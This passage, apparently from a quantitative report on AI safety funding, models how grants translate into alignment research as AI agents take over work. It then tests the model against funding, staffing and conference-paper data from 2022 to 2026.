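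Measured by computing power, a fixed amount of grant money would soon become insignificant. If a company tripled its safety computing every year along with the rest of its computing, a fixed $1 billion grant program would shrink by two-thirds each year relative to the company's computing. A funder who cares about the ratio should therefore ask companies for a share of their computing power, or plan a budget that grows with theirs.

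### If AI systems do much of the research

When part of the budget buys computing power at a constant price, the exponent becomes approximately *e*/(*e* + *s*), where *s* is the share that pays for people. The next table applies this formula to the $1 billion grant program and shows how the result would change as AI agents took over more of the work.

| Share of costs that pays for people | Added research, supply elasticity 1 | Range for elasticities of 0.5 to 2 |
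|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 9% to 18% |
| 90% | 14% | 9% to 19% |
| 50% | 18% | 13% to 22% |
| 20% | 23% | 20% to 25% |
| 0% | 28% | 28% |

In the earlier example of a project that agents mostly carried out, people still accounted for 90 percent of the cost. At that share, the grants' percentage effect is barely larger than it is without agents. If agents take over nearly all of the work, the effect roughly doubles, and the shortage of researchers is no longer an important source of uncertainty.

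Assuming a constant price looks realistic for a program of this size. Agents cost $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' alignment experiment. At that rate, $1 billion would keep about 28,500 agents running for a year, not counting the computing power for their experiments. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarizes an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million advanced agents at once. The program's agents would use less than a thousandth of that capacity. The program could still have trouble getting access to the most advanced models, and the price of computing power could rise if other demand grew faster than supply.

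The percentages also don't show the largest possible gain, which would come from agents making research cheaper. If every dollar paid for four times as much research, total alignment research would quadruple, but the grants would still add 13 percent because the baseline would grow by the same factor. Capability researchers can use the same agents, so the ratio of alignment to capability research would change only if agents were better at one than the other.

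### Does the formula fit 2022 to 2026?

Known funding growth predicts some of the known research growth since 2022, but not the largest jump. The test uses three funders with dated figures: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. They gave about $80 million for AI safety in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The funders' later figures imply about $214 million in 2024 and $387 million in 2025.

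There is no good total for 2022. A large new funder, the FTX Future Fund, granted roughly $32 million for AI safety between February and August that year, then closed in November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Some recipients had to return money. The test therefore assumes that 2022 funding was between the 2023 amount and $112 million, which is the 2023 amount plus the Future Fund's grants.

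If 85 percent of the funded work is new and the supply elasticity is 1, the growth in funding from 2022 to 2025 should have increased research by 76 to 106 percent. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 300 technical staff for 2022 and 604 for 2025, a rise of about 100 percent. The fitted growth rate of 21 percent a year implies a rise of 77 percent over the same three years. Both figures are within the predicted range, though 77 percent is close to its lower end.

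This test is weaker evidence than it seems. Students were becoming more interested in AI safety for other reasons, so money should explain only part of the growth in staff, and a formula that attributes all of it to money may overestimate the effect of funding. Funders also give more when they see more good people to fund, so growth in staff may have caused some of the growth in funding. The test also leaves out company spending, which probably rose faster than grants did.

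As a second test, the next table compares safety's share of conference papers in each year with the change in funding one year earlier, because a paper takes months to write. Using the share assumes that the number of safety papers would otherwise have grown as fast as the number of all papers.

| Year of papers | Change in funding one year earlier | Predicted rise in safety's share | Actual rise |
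|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, or a fall | None, or a fall | 172% |
| 2025 | 2.7 times | 56% | 46% |
| 2026 | 1.8 times | 30% | 37% |

The formula did reasonably well for 2025 and 2026 but failed completely for 2024. Safety's share of papers almost tripled soon after one of the field's largest funders collapsed. The most likely reason for the increase is that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made language models, and how to control them, a popular subject. Most safety papers also have no visible link to the funders in the test.

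The two better predictions also have weaknesses. The 2023 figure for Coefficient Giving comes from an outside count of its AI safety grants, while the later figures are its own and include security and fieldbuilding, so the 2.7-fold rise is probably overstated. Funders also record a grant's full amount in the year they approve it, even when it covers several years. An $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 covered five years.

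The one-year delay is another assumption. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traced 323 events in the field since 2005, found that money and research attention rarely rise together and that one tends to follow the other by years. With so few data points, an analyst who tried several delays would probably find one that seemed to fit.

The choice of funding data matters less for 2026. Investors put about $369 million into AI safety companies in 2024 and $626 million in 2025, according to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026). Adding these investments to the grants lowers the prediction for 2026 only from 30 to 28 percent. The source is a market research vendor, but any figures that grew at about the same rate would give a similar result.

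The test cannot narrow the range for the supply elasticity, either. Values from 0.5 to 2 predict rises of 19 to 42 percent for 2026, and the actual rise of 37 percent is consistent with most of them. A forecast that ignored money and assumed safety's share would grow as fast as it had the year before would have been 46 percent. That is off by 9 percentage points, compared with 7 for the forecast that included money.

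The papers of 2027 will be a somewhat better test, because the same three funders expect to give about 2.8 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If all of that money goes to AI safety and is spent quickly, the formula predicts that safety's share will rise from 8.3 to about 13 percent. If only half of the increase reaches researchers in time, it predicts 11 percent. Extending the recent trend without considering funding gives 10.6 to 11.5 percent, so a share of 11 percent would do little to distinguish between the explanations. A share of 14 percent would be evidence that money matters at least as much as the formula assumes, and a share below 10 percent would suggest that it matters less or takes longer to work.
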